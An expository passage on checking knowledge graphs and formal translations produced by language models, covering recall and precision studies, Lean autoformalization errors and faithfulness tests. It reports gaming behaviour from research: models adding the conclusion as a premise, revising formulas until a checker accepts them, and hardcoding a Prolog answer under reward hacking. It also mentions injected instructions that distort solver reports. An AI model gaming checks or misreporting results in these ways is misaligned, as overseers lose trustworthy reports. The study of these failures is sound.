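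Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSchemaKG*, measured recall directly. They used Llama 3 8B to extract graphs with 5.9 billion links in the largest, then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, read a sample of the texts and list the facts that were missing. For relations between entities, recall was 90.1% on Wikipedia and 84.6% on web pages. A second test gives a less favourable picture. Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages with different kinds of help:

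| Information given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Triples about entities | 65.1% |
| Triples about events | 92.7% |
| The original passage | 99.3% |

The entity triples closed only about a third of the gap between having no information and having the full passage. They apparently left out much of what was needed to answer the questions, even though the judge had found most of the entity relations present. Event triples did far better because their nodes can describe whole events, such as "the manufacturer recalled heater H2". A graph of event triples keeps more of the text, but partly as sentences inside nodes, which a simple rule about heaters and valves can't parse.

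Comparing a graph with a human-made answer key avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Chepurova and colleagues used Text2KGBench, a collection of sentences paired with reference triples. Using GPT-5.1 as a judge, they found that 48.8% of the reference triples in the Wikidata part had no support in their own sentence. For example, one sentence describes a series of pictures about the Great Migration of African Americans, but its reference triple gives the ethnic group of the painter Jacob Lawrence, whom the sentence never names. After they removed the unsupported triples, recall with one model still ranged from 43% for culture to 83% for politics. Between 70% and 91% of the triples that model extracted matched nothing in the key. Many of these may be correct, because the key covers only a few relations per subject, so the comparison can't establish precision.

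### How many triples are correct

Estimates of precision vary even more:

- Bai and colleagues' judge accepted 99.1% of entity triples from Wikipedia and 95.7% from web pages.
- In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), an analysis of 6,014 triples from an automated research system found problems in 2.4%. Most of these were loosely related to the evidence but not directly stated in it, and 0.65% had no basis in it at all.
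- Five people checked every triple from three MINE articles for Choi and colleagues. With Qwen2.5 7B, the weakest model in the study, about 84% of SocraticKG's triples had support in the text.
- Hu and colleagues estimated that experts would accept only 47.6% of the triples in the class that fitted their schema best.

The last figure comes from difficult medical texts, and the system kept doubtful triples to avoid losing correct ones. In a sample from the earlier guidelines, where expert review contributed to the scores, about 94% of the triples in the highest-quality group were correct. Even so, the contrast shows why a well-formed graph needs a separate check of its content. *TRIAGE* (2026) distinguishes whether the source supports a triple, whether the triple fits the schema and whether it contradicts other triples. The invented claim that Bolt supplies valve V7 fails only the first check.

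Automated judges make large evaluations affordable, but they need checking too. Chen and colleagues tried four models as judges on 249 triples that five experts had also assessed. The best, GPT-4.1, gave exactly the same scores as the experts 81% of the time. A high accuracy figure from a company that sells extraction software is weak evidence unless the company discloses which texts it tested, which judge it used and how many facts the software missed.

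### A source for every link

If each triple comes with its source sentence, a reviewer doesn't have to search the files. For triple 5, they see "Bolt supplies valve V9, which is part of heater H3" and can confirm the link in seconds. They can also see that triple 8 leaves out the word "alleges".

A language model can find these sentences. The system in *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) asks one to label the support for each triple as explicit, implicit or inferred and to rate its strength. It then calculates

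confidence = base × evidence factor × strength + adjustment

The evidence factor is 1 for explicit support, 0.85 for implicit and 0.7 for inferred. The adjustment adds 0.15 if earlier triples agree with the new one and subtracts 0.3 if they contradict it. A triple with a base of 0.9, implicit support of strength 0.8 and agreement from earlier triples gets 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15, or about 0.76. This can be read as a 76% chance of being right only if someone has compared such scores with triples that people have checked.

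A simpler program can test whether the names and numbers in a triple occur in its source. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) uses this test to catch a graph that lists net cash as 27.2 billion kronor when the report gives 27.1 billion. The test also flags "The Group" as an invented subject if those words aren't in the sentence, even if the sentence is about the group. A false relation between two names that do occur in the source would pass.

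A reviewer can miss a wrong merge even after carefully checking the source sentence. Suppose another document is about an unrelated firm, Acme Tools, but calls it just "Acme". The sentence "Acme supplies valve V9" would seem to support the link, even though the program has attached the link to the wrong company. The reviewer would need to read more of the document to notice the error.

Checking a graph's links against their sources also doesn't reveal what the graph lacks. In *An Interaction Language Model*, Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of physical processes related to diffusion, with supporting paragraphs for every link. They collected 983 papers, but only 145 contributed a link. The others either yielded nothing that passed the filters or were never processed because of the cost. A reader could verify every link in the graph without learning anything about the other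 838 papers. Ganguly and colleagues published the extraction records, which show which papers contributed.

### Checking 100,000 links

Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to compare a link with its source sentence. Checking a graph of 100,000 links would then take about 556 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work, not counting breaks or links that require more context.

Methods that preserve more facts make this worse. With Claude Sonnet 4, SocraticKG produced 14,849 triples from the 100 MINE articles, while a single direct prompt produced 4,417 and preserved 86.8% of the facts. SocraticKG therefore produced about 148 triples per article, which take about 50 minutes to check, whereas most people could read the article itself in five minutes.

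A random sample is enough to estimate precision. If a reviewer checks n links and a share p of them is wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a reviewer checks 400 links, which takes a little over two hours, and finds 20 errors, p is 5% and the margin is about 2 percentage points. The whole graph then probably contains between 3,000 and 7,000 false links. If the reviewer finds no errors in 300 links, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, so there could still be nearly 1,000 false links.

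The sample doesn't show where the remaining errors are, and it can easily miss a rare kind. If one link in 1,000 is reversed, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no reversed links. When a particular answer matters, it makes more sense to check the links behind it. Acme's support consists of three triples, so checking them takes a minute.

Estimating recall requires a sample of passages instead of links. Someone has to list the facts in each passage before looking at the graph, then search the graph for each one under all the names and relations the program might have used. The passages have to come from the original files, including documents that contributed no links, or the estimate will leave out the places where the program missed every fact.

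## Turning reasoning into logic that a program can check

Someone who has compared the three triples about Acme with their sources still has to decide whether the conclusion follows from them. A solver can take over that decision if a language model writes the facts, the rule and the question in a formal language. In first-order logic, where ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ∀ means "for all", the recall case looks like this:

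```
Supplies(Acme, V7)
Contains(H2, V7)
Recalled(H2)
∀ s, p, h:  Supplies(s, p) ∧ Contains(h, p) ∧ Recalled(h)  →  Implicated(s)

Question: Implicated(Acme)?
```

From here on the solver works without the language model. It matches the rule to the facts, concludes Implicated(Acme) and keeps a record of what it used. If a solver can prove a statement, the answer is "true", and if it can prove the opposite, the answer is "false". Otherwise the answer is "uncertain". It would return "uncertain" for Bolt, because the formulas neither prove nor rule out that Bolt is implicated. Some logic languages treat whatever they can't prove as false and would answer "no" instead.

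Logic-LM and LINC introduced this use of language models in 2023. Logic-LM passes its formulas to external solvers, and LINC passes them to the theorem prover Prover9. LeanReasoner followed in 2024 with Lean. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) cites a success rate of only 10–15% for models of that time, such as GPT-4, when they tried to write the formulas and the proof together. In the paper's own experiments, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote both together, and 87–99% of the results compiled, meaning Lean accepted the code.

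The solver's check shows that the conclusion follows from the formal premises. The premises may still be false or incomplete, as with the misread parts list and the lost supply record. A translation error may also give them a different meaning from the original text.

### A reversed rule

Suppose the company's purchasing policy states that only certified suppliers may deliver. A model could turn this into either of two formulas:

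```
correct:   ∀ x:  MayDeliver(x) → Certified(x)
reversed:  ∀ x:  Certified(x) → MayDeliver(x)
```

The correct formula makes certification a requirement, while the reversed one turns it into a permit. Acme has a certificate and Bolt has none, so the solver answers as follows:

| Question | Correct rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| May Acme deliver? | Uncertain | True |
| May Bolt deliver? | False | Uncertain |

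With the reversed rule, the solver validly derives that Acme may deliver. But the policy doesn't settle whether Acme may deliver, because Acme might lack a contract. The reversed rule also no longer excludes Bolt. A solver that treats unproved statements as false would still reject Bolt, so a tester who tried only Bolt would get the expected answer and miss the mistake.

Some errors are easier to notice. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists a few that cause problems for a solver, such as an unclosed bracket or two names for the same relation. If the facts use "Supplies" and the rule uses "Supply", the solver treats them as separate relations and can't reach the conclusion about Acme.

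The worst translation errors produce a statement that a program can still prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. Every continuous function f on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum, so there is one point x where f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y. If a model swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement requires only that each y has some x with f(x) ≥ f(y). That is trivially true, since x can be y itself. Lean accepts the statement and a prover will quickly find a proof, but that proof doesn't establish the original theorem.

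Contradictions are dangerous for a similar reason. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if a translation contains both "H2 is recalled" and "H2 is not recalled", the solver can prove that Bolt, or any other firm, is implicated.

### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured translation errors on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. The models had to write each statement in Lean without proving it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the translations that compiled, except those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which GPT-5.2 graded alone. GPT-5.2 also graded its own translations. Three people reviewed every rejected translation from the GPT-5.2 agent, which could consult Lean and revise its work. AI reviewers checked the rejected translations from the other systems in the table.

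| System | Compiled | Translation errors found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 1.3% |

Both columns are shares of the 227 statements, so more than a quarter of the agent's translations that compiled misstated the text. The two newer models did far better, but their error rates are minimums because nobody reviewed the translations that the grader accepted, and the AI reviewers missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested them against human labels. The textbooks are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

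The agent's high error rate came largely from its tools. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the graders accepted 45 of them. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, it produced 203 that compiled, and the graders accepted 127. Error messages help a model find code that Lean accepts, but that code may no longer state the intended theorem.

One of the agent's translations was of the claim that a set of square matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The formal version left out the textbook's unstated assumption that all the matrices are invertible. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

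Revising a translation until Lean accepts it can also hide the mistakes that a check should find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices had incompatible dimensions. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the system kept revising it until it had corrected the student's error.

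Kim and colleagues tested two models on 303 reasoning problems in ordinary English, which is less precise than textbook mathematics and requires the model to define its own predicates. They checked whether the models distorted the premises to make a proof succeed. They found no sign that either model did this systematically when it wrote the formulas and the proof together. The models mostly reported that they couldn't prove the statement, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

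The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages and told the models not to alter the premises in the second. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the new premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed anything in the second stage, but it made errors in the first. One problem stated that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the statement about Tokyo as a statement about the last summer Olympics, which made the proof trivial. GPT-5 kept the two separate, failed to connect them and added the conclusion as a premise, but then answered "uncertain".

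### Ways to catch a translation error

A program can find GPT-5's additions by comparing the premises before and after the proof. This comparison could not reveal DeepSeek-R1's error, which was already in the first version, and a language model acting as judge missed it too.

Comparing independent translations of the same text can reveal errors. If a model translates the policy twice and reverses the rule in one translation, a solver can show that the two formulas differ, because a certified firm without permission to deliver satisfies one and violates the other. Zhang and colleagues made a related comparison, between 40 of their agent's translations that an expert had confirmed and accepted translations of the same statements by the agent's other configurations. For 113 of 183 pairs, Lean proved that each version implied the other. The remaining 70 pairs are unresolved, since failing to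 find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ. Translations that agree can also both be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues asked a model to prove a statement and, in a separate run, to prove its opposite. If both attempts succeed, something is wrong with the premises. On one dataset, this check found seven problems whose premises contradicted each other in the original English text.

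Translating the formula back into words helps people who don't read logic check it. A manager would probably notice that "every certified supplier may deliver" isn't the company's policy, but would have to read closely, since the actual policy uses nearly the same words. *LeanSide* translates its formulas back into words, and only 4 of its 40 unfaithful steps involved an error in that translation.

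Models can grade far more translations than people can, but their verdicts become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Then, as Zhang and colleagues work out,

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If m and f are both 10% and 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, the figure drops to 8%. Similarly, GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the two newer models' translations, but the reviewers classified only four of those as errors.

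Human review has limits too. On the rejected translations, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time. The majority also overlooked two errors that Lean later confirmed, one of them a missing condition, a ≤ b, without which the statement was false. People and solvers can complement each other, since a solver can find a counterexample and a person can judge whether the text was meant to exclude it.

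### Three ways to build the structure

Reasoning can be made checkable without translating all of it into logic. Three systems build a graph at different stages, and each still requires people to take something different on trust.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, have an agent build its graph while it analyses data. The agent is a language model that writes and runs code over several rounds. Suppose it loads a table of heaters and counts the recalled ones that contain valve V7:

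1. The system records which variables each calculation used, so the count has a link back to the table.
2. A command named "bind" attaches a sentence to the result, such as "412 recalled heaters contain valve V7".
3. A command named "infer" derives a further sentence from earlier ones and states the reason, for example that Acme should expect about 412 claims.

A claim is traceable if links lead from it back to the raw data. "Bind" rejects a value that doesn't exist, but it would accept the count of 412 even if the agent wrongly described it as the number of heaters that exploded. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the check enforces provenance, "not semantic truth". No solver checks the "infer" steps either. During training, a separate verifier judged whether each conclusion followed, and the model lost reward for unsupported ones.

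Jin and colleagues' model has 8 billion parameters and scored 73.7 overall on four data-analysis benchmarks, about the same as an agent based on the much larger Claude 4.5 Opus (73.2). A judge could recover 87.6% of the model's claims from the graph, while the best figure for agents that left only an ordinary transcript was 78.5%, from GPT-5.4. But a high recovery rate doesn't guarantee a useful answer. When they left complete worked tasks out of the training, this rate rose to 95.0%, while the score on questions about tables fell from 73.6 to 6.2.

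*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a chain of thought that a model has already written. It splits the chain into a graph with five levels (goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation) and sends each piece to auditors, which can be programs, language models or human experts. For example, a program can check arithmetic, while a person might judge a medical claim. Each auditor sees only some of the pieces, which makes it harder to copy a company's model from its reasoning. The auditors vote on each piece, a blockchain records the results, and auditors who vote wrongly risk a fine.

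The design is meant to withstand up to 30% malicious auditors. In one of its worked examples, 10% of human auditors are malicious and the honest ones are wrong 30% of the time. A single vote is then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and a majority of five independent votes is correct with probability 0.73. The whole audit succeeds if a large enough weighted share of the pieces got the right verdict, which is a weaker standard than a proof has to meet. If the auditors judge nine steps correctly but let through the false statement that H2 contains V9, the share is high and the company still blames Bolt. Splitting a text after it is written also can't show that the text produced the answer.

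In SCOPE, the system by Zhou and Li in which a small model picks operations from a fixed list, there is no prose to split. The model has only 135 million parameters and 194 operations to choose from. One family of problems asks for a proof that an expression is never negative. At each step the model chooses an operation, and an engine subtracts a square from what is left:

R_out = R_in − mℓ²

For x² − 6x + 9 + 2y², the engine first uses m = 1 and ℓ = x − 3, subtracting (x − 3)² to leave 2y². It then uses m = 2 and ℓ = y, subtracting 2y² to leave 0. The expression is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

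SCOPE proved 191 of 218 test problems. A model with 7 billion parameters that wrote proofs as free text proved 18 and took 37.5 times as long. An earlier version of SCOPE had solved only 117, and every failure began at the last step of the chain. Zhou and Li traced these failures to the model choosing each operation based on the engine's previous result instead of the current one. Fixing this raised the score to 191. They could diagnose the problem this precisely because every choice and intermediate result was recorded.

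SCOPE handles only a narrow range of problems. It receives them as structured numbers, so it avoids translation from English, and programmers must supply every operation in advance. After an extension to 220 operations, the full system proved 60% of the 3,536 problems it could attempt from a public library.

| System | When the graph arises | What checks a step | What people still have to trust |
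|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph | During the analysis | A program for the data links; no solver for inferences | The sentences attached to the data |
| TRUST | After the model has written its reasoning | Votes by programs, models and people | The splitting of the text and the auditors' judgement |
| SCOPE | As the model chooses operations | An exact engine, then Lean | The formal statement of the problem |

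### A complete trace for every patient

A check on a medical system can cover a lot and still leave the main question open. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes an engine that explains the output of an existing diagnostic program for dengue, malaria and influenza. For each patient and disease, the engine lists the facts, the rules it applied and any recommended tests. It can recommend a test only if the relevant evidence is missing and a fixed policy lists that test.

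The engine separately tracks whether anyone measured a feature, how completely the system can represent it, and whether it points towards the disease. A normal blood count, for example, doesn't support dengue, but it was still measured. To test whether these distinctions mattered, Das and colleagues treated unsupportive or partly represented measurements as missing in 90 traces, and the recommendations changed in 20. In ten dengue traces, the engine advised fluids and rest instead of urgent review. Every rule still ran correctly, so the error was in the translation, which recorded "partly represented" as "not measured".

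All 33,867 traces, from 11,289 patients, contained both facts and a report, but this test established only that the two fields weren't empty. A stricter validator caught all 450 errors that Das and colleagues had planted, such as an unknown rule or a source file that didn't exist. In another check, two records of whether evidence was available agreed in 99.29% of cases. The 12,117 mismatches came from five recurring labelling conflicts.

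Das and colleagues claim that people can audit the engine's structure, but explicitly do not claim that its conclusions are clinically correct. Two of them are doctors, but their clinical review covered only the recommendation policy. If the disease knowledge contained a wrong rule about dengue, the engine would apply it to every patient and produce a complete trace each time.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

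The method has gone furthest in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests can reveal bugs but can't show that none are left, because they can't try every input. The number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

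According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, the project used software to convert each existing fuzz test into a formal specification. Claude then had to prove that no input below the size limit could make the compiled program fail. The Rocq Prover, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the result. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

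Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A reader who would need six years for the Fermat proof would need more than 80 for these at the same speed. But nobody has to read them if the specifications and the checker are right. The specifications cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the specified property as a normal exit, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

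A library with this guarantee can still return a wrong result, as long as it doesn't crash. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties and the assumptions instead of calling software "formally verified". A proof about compiled code avoids some assumptions, since nobody has to trust the compiler or define the meaning of every programming language, but someone still has to check the models of the processor and of Linux against the real ones. Keles also notes that famous verified systems, such as the compiler CompCert, had bugs despite years of expert scrutiny, and AI now produces proofs much faster than experts can examine what the proofs state.

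### Why code is easier to translate than a company policy

A processor instruction that adds two numbers has a defined effect on the machine, and "the program reads outside its memory" can be stated just as exactly. The fuzz tests were already code, so Claude didn't have to interpret an English sentence. Turning a requirement into logic is harder when it is written in English. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published standard. This is a stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, but someone has to confirm that the formal version of the standard matches the document.

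Everyday claims often have no single exact meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) names this ambiguity as one of the two main obstacles to translation, and combines language models with fuzz testing and active learning, a method that selects informative cases to ask about. One of the two formulas above gets the direction of "Only certified suppliers may deliver" right, but it doesn't specify who issues the certificate, whether a firm needs it on the day of the order or the day of delivery, or whether the rule covers a subcontractor's driver. Keles sees the same difference within software. People can define a database's job mathematically, whereas a user interface, like a car seat, has to suit its users.

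The company could make its policy more exact by defining a certified supplier as one listed in a particular register on the day of delivery. A solver could then apply the rule to thousands of deliveries. If Acme's certificate expires while a lorry is on the road, the solver will report a violation, and a manager will have to decide whether the policy was meant to cover that case.

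## Whether the graph produces the answer or only accompanies it

A model that picks Acme because the name occurs often in the files can still write a correct explanation or graph afterwards. Its hidden states may already determine the answer before it writes the three triples about Acme, valve V7 and heater H2. The graph would look the same if the model had worked the answer out from it.

### Editing the graph

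A tester can distinguish the two cases by changing the graph and asking again:

| Edit | Answer if the model relies on the graph |
|---|---|
| Replace Acme with Bolt as the supplier of V7 | Bolt |
| Delete the triple that places V7 in H2 | Not enough information |
| Change the status of H2 from "recalled" to "on sale" | No supplier |
| Add that Core has a warehouse in Ulm | Acme, as before |

The last edit is a control, because a model that changes its answer after every edit isn't following the graph either. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) edits nodes, links and paths in this way to explain which parts of a graph an answer depends on.

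If the model still has access to the original files, it may reasonably keep answering Acme because they contradict the edited graph. The tester should therefore remove the files or tell the model to rely on the graph. A switch to Bolt shows that the model uses a graph it is given, but the model may still have ignored its own graph when it first answered.

How much the graph can explain depends on how the system uses it. There are three common arrangements:

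- The model reads the graph and writes the answer itself.
- A program computes the answer from the graph.
- A program computes the answer, but the model has already solved the problem in words and written the graph to fit.

Readers can see the whole inference only if a program computes the answer and the model didn't build the graph to fit an answer it had already produced. Even then, a translation error can put a false fact into the graph, but readers can check every step from the facts to the answer.

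### Models that read a graph and answer freely

In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the one above on 4,028 questions about facts in Wikidata, such as the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. They made five versions of the graph for each question and kept the question and its four answer options the same. The table shows how often the model, Qwen3.5-35B, chose the right option when the system always consulted the graph.

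| Graph | Right option in the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Euro | 60.9% |
| Plausible wrong answers added | Euro | 59.3% |
| Highly connected entities added | Euro | 59.9% |
| A necessary link removed | Insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Answer replaced | French franc | 42.4% |

Extra facts made little difference, but accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points when the graph contradicted the real answer. The model's memory is the likely reason, although accuracy doesn't show which wrong option the model chose. The drop might be smaller for the company's private records, since a model hasn't memorized who supplies valve V7.

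Some systems save time by skipping the graph when a question looks easy enough to answer from memory. One such filter avoided 68% of the lookups, but accuracy fell to 32.7% on questions whose answers had been replaced in the graph. The filter checks only the question, so it can't detect that the graph's answer has changed.

Pham and colleagues also tried marking the facts most relevant to each question. This raised accuracy on intact graphs from 62.8% to 69.0%, but lowered it on graphs with a missing link from 55.4% to 47.4%. The remaining facts about France still looked relevant, although they no longer led to a currency. Adding a separate check of whether the facts were sufficient raised accuracy on graphs with a missing link to 67.9%. However, about 99% of those graphs contained an entity named "Unknown", which may have revealed that a link was missing.

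In those tests the researchers supplied the graph. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) instead edited structures that the models had written themselves. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into the answer. In one task, the model fills in a list of true-or-false items about a chemistry answer, each worth some points, and then grades the answer. If the tester changes a two-point item from true to false, the grade should fall by two. The table averages their results for 12 open models.

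| Task | What the model writes first | Answer matches the structure | Answer matches before and after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | List of true-or-false items | 63% | 46% |
| Checking facts | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking a claim against a table | Database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Values of its variables at each step | 46% | 23% |

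The largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74% to 16% on predicting a program's output. It could probably work out the output directly from the program, so it didn't need the edited steps. Models also followed edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that fixed a wrong one. This is awkward for a reviewer, who normally edits a graph to correct it.

With the most strongly worded instruction to trust the structure, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that passed the edit test rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model to follow edits raised the chemistry pass rate to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the pass rate at 29%, so the model became much better at the task without relying more on what it had written.

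When a program computed the answer, the gap between the last two columns usually shrank to less than 3 percentage points. This is partly by construction, because the model then only has to copy the edited structure into the program's input. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation. But the program also prevents a capable model from taking a shortcut, so the smaller gap doesn't show whether the program helped by doing the calculation or by blocking the shortcut. The tests used models without extended reasoning, and newer models may behave differently.

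A system can also compute part of an answer from the graph and take the rest from the model's memory. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. Earlier systems find the directors in the graph but rely on the model's memory for their nationality, so they might wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British. Liu and colleagues' system looks up nationality in the graph too.

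One paper scores each answer 1 if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model completes it from memory and 0 if it comes from memory alone. On a set of complex questions with GPT-4.1-mini, two earlier systems averaged 0.30 and 0.37, while the paper's new system averaged 0.69 and was also more accurate. This method records where each answer came from, so it doesn't require editing the graph. It also distinguishes correct answers that used the graph from those that didn't, which accuracy alone can't do. Models without access to the graph answered many of the simpler questions correctly but scored 0.

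Using another model to judge whether an answer relied on the graph is easier but less informative. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) used such a judge, which classified at least 90% of the correct answers as relying on the graph. A judge can confirm that the graph supports the answer "Acme", but that answer would also pass if the model had guessed it because the name appears often.

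### Programs written to fit an answer

Having a program compute the answer may not solve the problem, because the model still writes the program. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, studied what happens when training rewards the result. Prolog is a programming language built on facts and if-then rules, much like the recall rule. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,750 school arithmetic problems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts and training favours those with higher rewards.

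They compared three sets of rewards:

- The answer reward gave most points for a program that returned the right number, and some for Prolog syntax and the required layout.
- The similarity reward added points for resembling a reference program.
- The structure reward also gave points for intermediate facts and calculations in Prolog, and cut them by 80% if the program simply stated the answer. Its emphasis shifted from layout to correctness during training.

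They also varied the prompt. "Base" gave a minimal template, "Struct" a more detailed one, "Declare" required a named fact for every number in the problem, and "Reflect" told the model to review its reasoning. A program counted as structured if it had at least one definition besides the final one and at least one calculation in the expected notation. The table gives percentages for 375 validation problems. When allowed several tries, the system ran up to 20 programs and stopped at the first that returned a number, even if it was wrong.

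| Prompt | Reward | One try: accuracy | One try: structured | Several tries: accuracy | Several tries: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Answer | 77.9 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 0.3 |
| Base | Similarity | 80.3 | 0.3 | 84.5 | 0.3 |
| Base | Structure | 82.7 | 0.3 | 82.9 | 0.0 |
| Struct | Answer | 85.3 | 1.1 | 89.9 | 1.6 |
| Struct | Similarity | 73.6 | 3.2 | 84.5 | 3.2 |
| Struct | Structure | 64.3 | 66.9 | 83.7 | 89.6 |
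| Declare | Answer | 34.4 | 49.6 | 66.9 | 94.7 |
| Declare | Similarity | 33.1 | 46.4 | 73.6 | 92.5 |
| Declare | Structure | 26.3 | 42.4 | 62.4 | 90.4 |
| Reflect | Answer | 74.4 | 0.8 | 88.5 | 1.3 |
| Reflect | Similarity | 79.7 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 0.3 |
| Reflect | Structure | 72.0 | 76.3 | 87.7 | 91.5 |

The most accurate model solved 337 of the 375 problems, but only 6 of its programs were structured. In one example, Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. She bakes half of the remainder today and a third of what is then left tomorrow. The model worked through all of this in prose, reached 10 and wrote:

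```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

Prolog returned 10. The program contains no cakes, halves or thirds, so a reader can't check the reasoning in it. In the recall case, the equivalent would be a program containing only the fact "Acme is implicated". A tester couldn't replace Acme in the supply record, because the program wouldn't include that record.

Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They conclude that accuracy trades off against auditability. The Declare models' programs, for example, were easy to inspect but often wrong.

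With the Reflect prompt and several tries, the structure reward lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points compared with the answer reward, while the share of structured programs rose from 1.3% to 91.5%. The prompt also mattered, since the Declare prompt produced structured programs under every reward and the Base prompt produced them under none.

A model may still solve the problem before it writes a structured program. All four prompts asked for reasoning in words before the Prolog code, and the structure score can't show whether the model had already worked out the result. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) found that three reasoning models often solved planning and other constraint problems before translating them for a solver, although the task was only to translate. Solving the problems first was not associated with higher accuracy.

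The remedy was to withhold the specific values from the model, which writes its translation with placeholders that a program fills in later. This removed nearly all of the solving in advance without lowering accuracy. For the recall, the company could have the model write the rule without seeing the supplier records, then load the records into the solver. The model couldn't tailor the rule to Acme because it wouldn't have seen the name.

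The solver's answer must also reach the user unchanged. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) shows that a model reporting a solver's verdict can misstate it when the model's input contains malicious instructions. Displaying the solver's output directly is safer.

### Training models to write graphs that run

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, left out the prose. They trained four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to answer with a graph that a program can execute. One problem says that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. A graph for it might be:

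```
april = 48
two   = 2
may   = april / two     (24)
total = april + may     (72)
```

The model writes the numbers and operations, and a program works out the values in brackets. The last value is the answer.

The models first learned from examples of such graphs and then through reinforcement learning. On arithmetic problems, they received rewards for a valid graph, a correct result and intermediate values that matched a reference graph. On logic problems, they received rewards for choosing the right facts and connecting them correctly. The table gives average scores for the four models.

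| Task | Text, from examples | Text, reinforcement | Graph, from examples | Graph, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ (school arithmetic with altered operators) | 24% | 8% | 33% | 35% |
| iGSM (generated arithmetic) | 49% | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40% | 61% | 14% | 19% |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 4% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| ProofWriter (logic proofs) | 48% | 10% | 48% | 61% |

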